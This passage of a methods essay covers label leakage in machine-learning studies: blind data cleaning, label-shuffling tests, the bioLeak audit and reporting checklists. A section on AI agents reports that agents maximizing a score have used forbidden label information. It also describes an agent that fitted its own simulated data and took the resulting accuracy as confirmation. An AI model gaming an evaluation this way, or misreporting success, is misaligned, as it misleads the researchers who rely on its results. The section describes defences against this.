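Rubin (2008) makes a similar case for studies of cause and effect. *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* defines the design of a study as everything researchers do with data before seeing any outcomes. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign treatments before anyone has an outcome, so the assignment can't systematically favour the treatment. Rubin argues that researchers who work with existing records should likewise match treated and untreated patients on characteristics such as age before looking at who recovered. If the groups are too different, they should reject the data. Cleaning belongs to design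 under this definition, and very little of it requires labels, even though training a classifier does.

### What blinding can miss

Some errors can be found only by comparing a patient's record with the label. For example, a patient labelled healthy might have a hospital letter describing a heart attack, and an analyst who can't see the label can't spot the conflict. The colleague who holds the labels can check for these cases separately, without seeing any predictions. The check should follow a rule written in advance and applied to both classes. Correcting a wrong label is better than deleting the patient.

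The label may also be visible outside its own column. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026), the original identifier of each record contained either a marker for "clean" or the exact category of its fault. File names can also reveal the label, and so can row order if a hospital entered all its ill patients first. The colleague should assign random codes, shuffle the rows, and hide columns that nearly amount to a diagnosis, such as heart medication. If the remaining columns together still reveal the diagnosis, she can show the analyst one column at a time, with the rows in a different order for each. An easy way to check the blinding is to ask the analyst to guess some diagnoses.

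Another objection is that blinding hinders exploration. *Debiasing techniques in science* (mathbabe, 2015) favors the idea but questions how it would work when an analyst explores the data first and forms a story from it. Klein and Roodman address the same worry, quoting a physicist whose team was so busy reducing background noise that it overlooked a large signal, which "could have been seen on the first day". They suggest exploring part of the data openly and keeping the rest hidden. For the hospital, the open part would be the training patients' data.

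Blinding also takes effort. Klein and Roodman report that it slowed the experiments they reviewed only because people checked their work more carefully before unblinding. Both support blinding, but their judgement roughly fits the experiment on 120 teams. A more serious concern in clinical trials is that blinded researchers might not notice that a treatment is hurting people. MacCoun suggests having a separate team with full access to the results monitor safety.

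### Reopening a decision

Researchers sometimes discover a mistake only after unblinding. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result everyone knows is wrong just because the analysis was blind, but they ask researchers to state which filters they applied after unblinding. Willroth and Atherton (2024) likewise accept that departing from a preregistered plan is sometimes necessary, for example after an error in data collection, and focus on reporting the change openly.

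For a cleaning decision, the analyst should write down what she found and how she came to look for it. She then turns the correction into a rule, applies it to every patient, reruns the whole analysis and reports both scores. The score from before the change is the blind result, and she labels the later one "post-blind", MacCoun and Perlmutter's term. A group at the University of California at Irvine did something similar in a test of Newton's law of gravity. An outsider kept the exact mass of one test weight secret until the physicists had finished their analysis. The physicists later improved the analysis and published both the new result and the original.

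If the post-blind score is much higher, readers should trust it less than the blind score until somebody tests the classifier on new patients.

### AI agents that can read the labels

An AI agent that cleans a table can often open every file in its folder, including the one with the labels. Telling it not to look is a weak safeguard, since agents told to maximize a score have often used information they should not have had. Keeping the labels on a machine the agent can't reach and having a separate program do the scoring is better. The agent may also try a thousand versions of the cleaning overnight, so the program should not return a test score for each one.

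The researchers who found labels in their record identifiers also tested whether any labels reached their AI model. They put a unique marker in every label cell and checked that no marker appeared in the model's inputs, logs or outputs. Then they changed all the labels and checked that the inputs and outputs stayed identical. This second check directly tests whether a step is blind to the labels, and it would also work for a cleaning agent if the agent's random choices could be fixed.

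Searching for suspicious words is less efficient. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can build agents, scanned all the files and logs that an agent could see for signs of leaked answers. Across seven tasks the scan flagged 348 passages, and a person who read them found no real leaks. In many of them, the agent had written "ground truth" about examples it had invented. The scan was deliberately oversensitive, which is reasonable if someone has time to read the results.

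An agent with internet access may find the labels online, or a model trained on them. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) blocked web addresses that would expose either, then had another AI model check the records of all 60 runs in case the blocklist was incomplete.

Hiding the labels doesn't help if the agent cleaning the data also creates it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a published method for classifying electrical pulses. It simulated pulses from a formula with different settings for each class and added noise. It then cleaned each pulse by fitting the same formula, which recovered the settings that defined the classes. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the gain in the original paper, and the agent took this as confirmation. The fitting needed no labels, but it made the task easy because it matched the agent's own simulation. Real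 pulses might not follow that formula.

A person who has seen the held-out patients can't forget them, but an operator can start a fresh copy of an agent for every fold, give it only the training cases, and apply the rules it writes to the held-out ones. This makes cleaning by judgement a fitted step like any other. It requires one run per fold, and the agent must not carry notes between runs. It also fails if the model remembers a public dataset from its training. *AppSci-Bench* checks for that by making sure the agent doesn't recognize the source of a task.

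### A cleaning log

The hospital's analyst could clean her table with a colleague's help. The raw table has 203 rows, three of them exact copies. The colleague removes the copies, sets aside 50 patients, and gives the analyst the other 150 in random order, with new codes and no diagnoses. The analyst looks through them and writes five rules. The colleague then runs the rules on the 50 held-out patients and fills in the last column.

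| What the analyst saw | Rule | Training patients affected | Held-out patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of 199 and 200 | Treat ages over 110 as missing | 2 | 0 |
| Very high weights at one clinic, which confirmed that it records pounds | Convert that clinic's weights to kilograms | 4 | 1 |
| Blood pressures of 0 | Treat 0 as missing | 5 | 2 |
| Cholesterol readings of 49, 52 and 61 | Treat readings above 20 as missing | 3 | 1 |
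| Patients with more than half of their protein levels missing | Exclude them, and make no prediction for such patients in future | 6 | 2 |

She finishes her program using shuffled diagnoses, and both sign and date the log. The colleague then releases the real diagnoses of the 150 training patients, 45 ill and 105 well. Five of the six excluded patients are ill, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The analyst asks the laboratory and learns that the heart ward had stored some blood samples too long before freezing them.

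She could still change the rule without inflating the test score, because the held-out diagnoses remain sealed. She keeps it because, if she filled the gaps with typical values, the classifier could recognize the ward's samples by those values and predict illness without using the biology. She records the reason, reports the exclusions by class, and checks whether anything else in the data identifies the ward's samples.

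The colleague now scores the classifier once on the 48 remaining held-out patients, and the AUC is 0.74. Disappointed, the analyst looks at the worst predictions and finds a patient whose cholesterol her rule had treated as missing. The laboratory's paper records show that all four readings above 20 had lost a decimal point. She changes the rule to divide such readings by ten, applies it to all four patients and retrains the classifier, and the AUC rises to 0.76.

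The correction is right, but she looked for it only because the score was low, and she began with the patients the classifier got wrong. She therefore reports 0.74 as the blind result and 0.76 as the post-blind result, and explains the change. With so few patients, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.08, so the 0.02 difference is far too small to show that the correction helped.

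## How can a finished result be tested for this kind of leakage?

Hiding the labels works only if the analyst does it before she starts cleaning. Reviewers and colleagues usually see an analysis after it is finished, when they can only look for signs that held-out labels influenced it. One good test is to deliberately break the link between features and labels, then see whether the analysis still appears to predict the labels.

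### Shuffling the labels

For the hospital's table, the label-permutation test works like this:

1. Go back to the raw data and shuffle the 200 diagnoses among the patients, leaving every other column alone.
2. Rerun the whole analysis, including cleaning, imputation, encoding, feature selection, tuning and cross-validation.
3. Record the score.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and compare the scores with chance and with the original score.

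The shuffled diagnoses are unrelated to the features, so the AUCs should average about 0.5. If the average is well above that, the analysis leaks.

Researchers more often use the test to ask whether a classifier has found any real pattern, as Ojala and Garriga (2010) do in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*. The P-value for that question is

P = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

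so if none of 999 shuffles matches the original score, P is 0.001.

Suppose again that all 1,000 proteins are noise and the analyst picks the best 20 using every patient's diagnosis, which gives an AUC of about 0.90. What the test tells her depends on when she shuffles:

| When she shuffles | Average shuffled AUC | P-value for her 0.90 | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selecting the proteins | 0.90 | About 0.5 | The analysis leaks |
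| After selecting the proteins | 0.50 | 0.001 | The proteins predict heart disease |

If she shuffles the diagnoses before selecting proteins, every rerun picks 20 proteins that happen to match the shuffled diagnoses, and the AUC is about 0.90 again. If she shuffles after selecting them, she keeps the 20 proteins that match the real diagnoses but not the shuffled ones, and the AUC drops to about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Her original score is then about nine standard deviations above chance, so she would mistake the leak for a real result.

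Published advice can lead people into this mistake. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining the model when a score looks too high, but retraining alone doesn't repeat a feature selection that came before it. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline*, a brain-scan study, avoided it by shuffling the diagnoses before any analysis, then rerunning the ranking of brain regions, the selection and the classification 1,000 times.

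Even with the correct test, a low P-value doesn't show that the score is free of leakage. A leak raises both the original and shuffled scores, so an AUC of 0.96 could be significantly better than shuffled scores averaging 0.90 and still be much too high. Subtracting the shuffled average's excess over 0.5 doesn't correct the score, because the same leak adds less to the score of a classifier that already predicts well. The analyst has to fix the leak and run the analysis again.

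Twenty shuffles are usually enough to find a large leak. For the hospital, the average of 20 shuffled AUCs has a standard error of about 0.01. If one run of the analysis with nested cross-validation takes an hour and 41 minutes, 20 shuffles take about 34 hours.

The result of a single label shuffle can be misleading. Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, trained classifiers for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on shuffled labels and tested them on real patients and healthy people from another dataset. The AUCs averaged 0.51, but with a standard deviation of 0.25. Sepsis changes the activity of most genes, so even a classifier trained on shuffled labels tends to separate the two groups, but whether it gives the patients the higher scores is due to chance.

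### What to shuffle and what to rerun

If each patient has several records, the analyst should shuffle diagnoses between patients, not between records. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies in which 20 to 80 people each contributed many sensor recordings unrelated to their health. A test that treated every recording as independent found a significant result in 70% to 80% of these studies. Shuffling by person and rerunning the analysis reduced this to between 2.5% and 10%, close to the intended 5%.

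The rerun also has to include any search for the best model. When Alve compared eight models on 40 simulated people and shuffled the labels only after choosing the best one, the false-positive rate was 24%. Repeating the search for every shuffle lowered it to 4%. There were only about 25 simulations, so both figures are rough. Repeating the search also raised the average AUC on shuffled labels from 0.48 to 0.56, which suggests that picking the best of eight models had itself inflated the score.

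If the data come from several hospitals, Alve recommends shuffling the labels within each hospital. This keeps each hospital's share of ill patients the same, so a classifier that only recognizes the hospital will still beat chance. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* applies a similar idea to repeated recordings. It shuffles diagnoses by person but deliberately puts recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets. The classifier can't learn anything about the disease, so a score above chance must come from recognizing individuals.

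### Leaks that shuffling can't find

Shuffling the labels can't expose marks that were already in the raw data, such as the decimal points in the heart ward's weights. Shuffling breaks the link between those marks and illness, so the AUC falls to 0.5 and the analysis passes the test. The same happens with a feature such as anti-hypertensive drugs. For the same reason, shuffling labels after normalisation could not settle the cancer microbiome dispute. Alve warns that a chance-level score on shuffled labels does not prove that the features contain no stand-ins for the label.

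The test also misses decisions that the program doesn't repeat. If the analyst deleted high cholesterol readings by hand because the patients were well, every rerun starts from a table without those readings. If she used all the diagnoses to find a cut-off and typed it in as `age > 58`, it stays at 58 under every shuffle. Shuffling could have exposed the leakage if she had written the search for the cut-off into the program.

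Shuffling the labels can also miss duplicates in the raw data. If one patient appears twice under different codes, the shuffle will often give the two rows different diagnoses, so matching the two rows no longer helps the classifier. The analyst has to look for duplicates separately.

### Other checks on the analysis

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change the held-out labels and compare the predictions | Any coded step that uses those labels | Decisions made by hand, marks already in the data |
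| Process one new case alone, without its label | Steps that need the label or the other cases | Features and cut-offs chosen earlier with all the labels |
| Replace the features with random numbers and rerun | Coded steps that can turn noise into a good score | Marks already in the data |
| Train on the raw data and on the processed data | Processing that adds information | Whether the added information is legitimate |
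| Remove one step at a time | Which step the score depends on | Two leaks that can replace each other |
| Inspect the most important features | Implausible features, repeated exact values | Small leaks spread over many features |
| Test on data that others collected and cleaned | Most leaks, including those made by hand | Faults that both datasets share |

Changing the held-out labels is the most direct of these checks for code. The analyst fixes the split and the random seed, records the predictions for one fold, swaps the held-out patients' "ill" and "well" labels in the raw table, and reruns everything. The predictions should not change. If any do, she can compare the tables after each step to find where the difference starts. One rerun is often enough to detect leaky feature selection, target encoding or oversampling.

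An even quicker test is to process one patient alone. The analyst takes a raw record, removes the diagnosis, and runs the record through the fitted steps. If a step needs the diagnosis, as filling in missing cholesterol values by outcome group does, the program will stop. If the program finishes, the result should match that patient's row in the table used for testing.

When she replaces the features with random numbers, she should keep the missing values in the same places and the same number of patients in each clinic. Otherwise the test could miss a leak in the imputation or the target encoding. Random numbers also lack the correlations of real features, which changes the results a model can get by chance. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) compared this check with shuffling the outcomes, for models that predict the properties of chemicals. When the modelling method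 could choose which features to use, it fitted the real outcomes with random numbers better than it fitted shuffled outcomes with real features, because correlated features offer fewer independent chances of a lucky match.

Ignoring correlations can cause the opposite error when an analysis combines several measurements of the same sample. *Cross-Scale Convergence in Epigenetic Gene Regulation* warns that shuffling the features in such an analysis makes agreement between measurements look rarer than it is. The 2007 comparison recommends using both checks where possible. A reader can try random numbers even without the original data, if the paper describes the method and gives the numbers of cases and features. The researchers applied their tests to several published models, some of which failed.

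Comparing raw and processed data, or removing one step at a time, requires more judgement. If batch correction raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95, it may have leaked the label or removed noise that hid a real difference. To help tell which, the analyst can change the held-out labels and rerun the correction.

An analyst can ask a specialist whether the model's ten most important features make sense, then count how often each exact value of those features occurs in each class. These checks would quickly have picked out the shrimp virus in the cancer microbiome data. An odd feature is a reason to trace its values back to the raw data, but it doesn't prove there is a leak.

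New data from elsewhere are the most demanding test, but the comparison has to be fair. The ten genes Kolev and colleagues chose separated sepsis patients from healthy people in the outside dataset with an AUC of 1.000. No classifier trained on shuffled labels matched this in 1,000 tries. Yet 12.5% of randomly chosen sets of ten genes matched it, and age and sex alone had an AUC of 0.88. The AUC was only 0.73 when the comparison group was intensive-care patients without infection, and at the usual threshold the classifier called 70 of the 75 uninfected patients septic. The AUC of 1.000 didn't come from leakage, but it is weak evidence that the test would help a doctor.

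### The bioLeak audit

Korkmaz's R package bioLeak automates several checks. It compares a model's score with scores on shuffled labels, tests whether folds correspond to batches, looks for features that predict the target suspiciously well, and searches for near-duplicate cases on opposite sides of the split.

Korkmaz tested the shuffled-label part on 9,000 simulated datasets, most of which contained a deliberately leaked feature. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm:

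| Leaked feature | No real signal, 100 cases | No real signal, 1,000 cases | Real signal, 100 cases | Real signal, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 57% | 100% |
| Average label of the same person's records | 85% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Average label of the batch | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Noisy copy of the label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Later value of a biomarker | 9% | 6% | 65% | 100% |

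Without a real signal, the test reliably found three of the four leaks. It could not detect the fourth, the later biomarker value, because that value carried no information about the label in those datasets. With a real signal and 1,000 cases, the test raised an alarm every time, even when nothing had leaked. An alarm therefore means that the model predicts better than chance, which a model without leakage should also do.

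The simulations kept each model's predictions fixed and shuffled only the labels, because retraining would have taken over 100 hours instead of 75 minutes. The package normally retrains the model for each shuffle, which should remove the slight excess of false alarms. But retraining can't recalculate a column that the analyst created before loading the data, so the test can miss leakage through that column, just as it can when the labels are shuffled after feature selection. Korkmaz also did not simulate leaky preprocessing, such as scaling or selecting features on the whole table, as a separate mistake.

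The scan of individual features flags any feature with an AUC of at least 0.95 by itself. In a smaller set of simulations without a real signal, it detected the noisy copy of the label in all 50 datasets but missed every other leak. A scan of all the features together flagged 74% of the leaky datasets and 6% of the clean ones. When the data contained a real signal, this scan also flagged the clean datasets.

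Korkmaz then tried the package on gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies, adding a much noisier copy of the label. This column had an AUC of 0.77, too low for the individual scan to flag, but the combined scan gave a warning. The full leaky analysis had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the careful one, but the two also differed in how they selected features and split the data. Changing one thing at a time showed that the leaked columns accounted for only 0.09 of the 0.20 gap.

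bioLeak is more useful for measuring a suspected leak than for clearing an analysis. If the analyst can run leaky and corrected versions on the same folds, the package estimates the inflation and its uncertainty. Korkmaz recommends at least 20 repeats, and says plainly that the audit can't prove the absence of leakage.

### Reporting standards

Checks like these need code and data, which readers often can't get. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and for 93% of the papers they did not. Reporting standards are meant to get researchers to include enough detail in the paper for others to spot a mistake.

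Kapoor and colleagues' checklist has 32 items for any science that relies on machine learning. Three concern leakage directly and require researchers to show that preprocessing and modelling used only training data, explain how they handled duplicates and related cases, and defend every feature as legitimate. Under other items, researchers report which cases they excluded, how they handled impossible values, and what they did to the data between the raw table and the model. They also have to give the percentage of missing data in each class, which could have drawn attention to the nearly empty civil-war test set.

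Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets go further on leakage, with 21 questions. Researchers have to argue that the training and test data are separate, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population they make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every leak. This is weak evidence, because they already knew what was wrong. Muchlinski and colleagues, for example, had a separate test dataset and might have answered in good faith that it was clean. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a wrong answer could falsely reassure reviewers, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

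Medicine has its own standards for prediction models. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report, replacing a 2015 version. Its definition of test data excludes any used to train, tune or choose a model. Reviewers can judge a study's methods with the companion tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). According to the fertility review *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), the tool requires researchers to repeat every development step inside resampling. If they balanced the classes, they also have to recalibrate the predicted risks and test on data with the original proportions. Reviewers in *Before Sepsis Strikes* used PROBAST+AI to check for feature selection outside resampling and for features that doctors wouldn't have when they need the prediction.

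Some evidence suggests that checklists improve reporting. Kapoor and colleagues note that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2018 came with code and data. The conference introduced a checklist the next year, and the share rose above 75%. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. More sharing makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't show that researchers made fewer of them. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way to score papers against the medical standard, but the score measures how completely a paper reports its methods, so a paper could get full marks for a leaky analysis if it described the analysis clearly.

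### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has only the paper can ask:

- In what order did the researchers split the data, fill gaps, encode categories, select features and balance the classes?
- How many cases of each class did they exclude or relabel, and could whoever decided see the labels?
- Did all the classes come from the same places and go through the same processing?
- Would every feature be available, with the same meaning, when someone uses the classifier on a new case?
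- How many models, settings and versions of the data did they try, and which scores did they use to choose?

If a paper says only "We used ten-fold cross-validation," the reviewer can't tell whether the preprocessing that used the labels came before or after the data was split, and should ask before trusting the score.

With the code and data as well, the reviewer can ask:

- Does the program start from the raw data, or from a table that somebody had already cleaned or imputed?
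- Do any lines use the held-out labels before scoring? Static analysis can help to find them.
- Do the held-out predictions stay the same when the held-out labels change?
- What is the average score over 20 shuffles of the raw labels, with every step rerun?
- Are there copies or near-copies across the split, or exact values that occur almost only in one class?
- How well does a baseline do if it sees only traces of how the data were handled?

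The reviewer should start with the raw data. If the program loads an already cleaned table, such as `final_clean.csv`, shuffling its labels can't test any processing done before the file was saved.
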